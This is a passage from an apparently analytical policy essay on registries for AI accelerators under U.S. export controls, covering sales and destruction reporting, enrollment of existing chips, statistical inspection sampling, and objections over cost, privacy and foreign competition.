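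A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A company in China can rent an accelerator in Malaysia without moving it, and the registry will still show the right owner and building. The BIS rule of November 2026 addresses remote use separately.

### Sales, repairs and destruction

A registry soon goes out of date unless owners report every change. *ICtoken* has each owner record its own step, but a dishonest seller could name a buyer who never received the chip. The registry could instead hold the seller responsible for the chip until the buyer confirms the sale and the chip signs a fresh random number at its new address.

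Collecting a signature from each chip only once would not stop a buyer who was part of the scheme. The company in Southeast Asia could have switched on each server, collected the signatures and then shipped it to China. The registry would therefore need new signatures at regular intervals and a visit to any site where chips stop responding.

False reports of destruction are a simpler way to remove a chip. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 accelerators and 3% fail in a year. The owner should report 1,500 failures but reports 1,800 and sells the 300 working chips. Inspectors doing a list-to-floor check will not look for those 300 because the registry has closed their entries, and those doing a floor-to-list check will not find them because they are no longer at the site.

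Someone other than the owner should therefore examine a failed chip before the registry closes its entry. A dead chip may be unable to return its ECID, and a dishonest owner could present the same chip twice, so the examiner should keep or crush it. If the manufacturer replaces failed chips under warranty, it could receive them and confirm their ECIDs. The registry should also keep closed entries permanently. If a chip listed as destroyed later returns a requested signature, the old entry is evidence of fraud.

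The amendment's records clause mentions location and current end-user, but not past owners or destruction. Commerce could still require reports on either if it decided it needed them to keep the record accurate.

### Chips already sold

A registry that began in 2027 would miss most existing chips unless someone enrolled them on site. The amendment's main requirement applies to a chip only when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that stayed in the same Malaysian data centre would not need a security mechanism, although Commerce could verify its ownership and location.

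The amendment does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This makes it easier to include older chips, because their owners could install software instead. But a chip without a private key could supply only its number.

A fuller enrollment of chips already sold could work as follows.

1. The chip company supplies the identifier and first buyer of every chip it has sold.
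2. Current owners declare their chips by a deadline, and each chip signs a random number from the registry.
3. The registry compares the declarations with the sales list.
4. Inspectors test a random sample of the declared chips on site.
5. Investigators trace the chips that nobody has declared, starting with the first buyers.

Suppose the company sold 1,000,000 chips. Owners declare 940,000 and prove that they destroyed another 30,000. The remaining 30,000 may be broken, lost or smuggled. Even if their holders never come forward, the registry has the chips' identifiers, so anyone who later finds one can identify it as missing. Without the sales list, the registry would contain only what owners chose to declare, like a country's baseline declaration of its missiles, and nobody would know that 30,000 chips were missing.

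Owners of old chips need a reason to enroll them. The registry could allow warranty repairs and legal resale only for enrolled chips, and a short amnesty might bring in firms that had bought from an unauthorised dealer in good faith. Neither measure would attract someone who knowingly bought smuggled chips and never expected a warranty.

### Ten thousand missing chips

Suppose a million AI chips exist and 1% of them, or 10,000, have no entry in the registry. The other 990,000 have correct entries and are divided equally among 100 declared data centres. As with accelerator G in the earlier example, testing every entry would not reveal the unregistered chips, so inspectors have to start with the chips they find on the data-centre floor and check whether each has an entry.

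If the missing chips are spread evenly among the declared sites, a chip picked at random has a 1% chance of being unregistered. By the same formula as for missiles, inspectors who take 300 readings have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. With 10,000 readings, they would find around 100 and could estimate that between 8,000 and 12,000 chips were missing.

If all 10,000 unregistered chips are in one declared data centre, the choice of sites matters more than the number of readings. Inspectors who take 30 readings at each of ten randomly chosen sites have only about a 10% chance of visiting the right one. Spreading the same 300 readings across all 100 sites, three at each, raises the chance of finding an unregistered chip to about 88%, because roughly half the chips at that one site are unregistered. Counting the accelerators might work as well, since the site would have about twice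 as many as it declared. Both methods require access to every hall, since the owner would otherwise put the extra chips in a locked one.

If the 10,000 chips are at an undeclared site, visits to declared sites will not find them, but other evidence, such as their power use, might. Each chip would draw around 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, so together they would draw about 15 megawatts. That would be noticeable in one building, but much less so if the owner divided the chips among 100 buildings drawing 150 kilowatts each. Investigators would then have to rely on informants, seized shipments or the manufacturing records described earlier.

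The dummy-server case had the opposite fault, because the entries remained after the chips were gone. If dummies had replaced 10,000 of a million registered chips, inspectors could read every label and find nothing wrong. Testing the silicon behind 300 randomly chosen entries would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one dummy.

### Objections

Much of the opposition in Washington concerns cost and feasibility. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) argues that the Chip Security Act and two related bills would add cost and uncertainty for American companies. It quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

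NVIDIA belongs to that association, but Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Act, says the company's representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, so NVIDIA's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that some form of tracking is practical, though it does not show that the tracking can withstand a determined smuggler.

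Inspections need not cost much compared with the chips. At $50,000 a visit, inspecting all 100 sites in the example would cost $5 million, which is less than 0.02% of the $30 billion that a million accelerators would be worth at $30,000 each. Delays could cost more, especially if a clerical error in the registry held up a large shipment.

A list of every large group of AI chips would be useful to spies, thieves and military planners, and software that reports a chip's location might also report what its owner is doing. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or devices that disable a chip outside an approved area. It covers only products designed or marketed for AI data centres, which excludes most people's computers. Fleet Intelligence's program only reads data, and outsiders can examine its code, but customers still have to trust NVIDIA with the data it collects.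 A government registry could collect less, since it needs a chip's identity and location but not information about the chip's work.

Companies want to hide how many chips they own and who sold them. The amendment applies the confidentiality rules of existing export-control law to the information Commerce collects. This would keep rivals from getting the list by asking for it, but it would also keep independent researchers from checking it for errors the way Parsovs checked Estonia's certificates. A hash commitment with separate layers, like the escrow proposed for North Korea, would let a company reveal a chip's location to an inspector without revealing its price or supplier. Commerce would then hold less data that it could read, so it would be less able to spot a suspicious pattern across several companies.

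Foreign buyers may not want an American agency to keep a list of their computers. The Townhall article compares the Act with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Its author, who voted for that law as a congressman, says the law led foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. He warns that buyers of AI chips could also switch to other suppliers. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

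The satellite example is a fair warning, but Huawei's sales are weak evidence about registries because they took place in a market where the United States already banned NVIDIA's best chips. They do not show what a buyer in Malaysia or France would do if asked to register. Registration could even make exports easier. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office, describes better smuggling detection as a way to allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries, and the 2026 amendment calls for recommendations from Commerce on how to relax controls for chips with security mechanisms.

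Huawei's chips pose a larger problem for a treaty. An American registry could list every NVIDIA chip and still omit those 572,000 accelerators. As with a sealed production list, Chinese factories would have to supply the missing entries, and neither country would readily trust the other's list.
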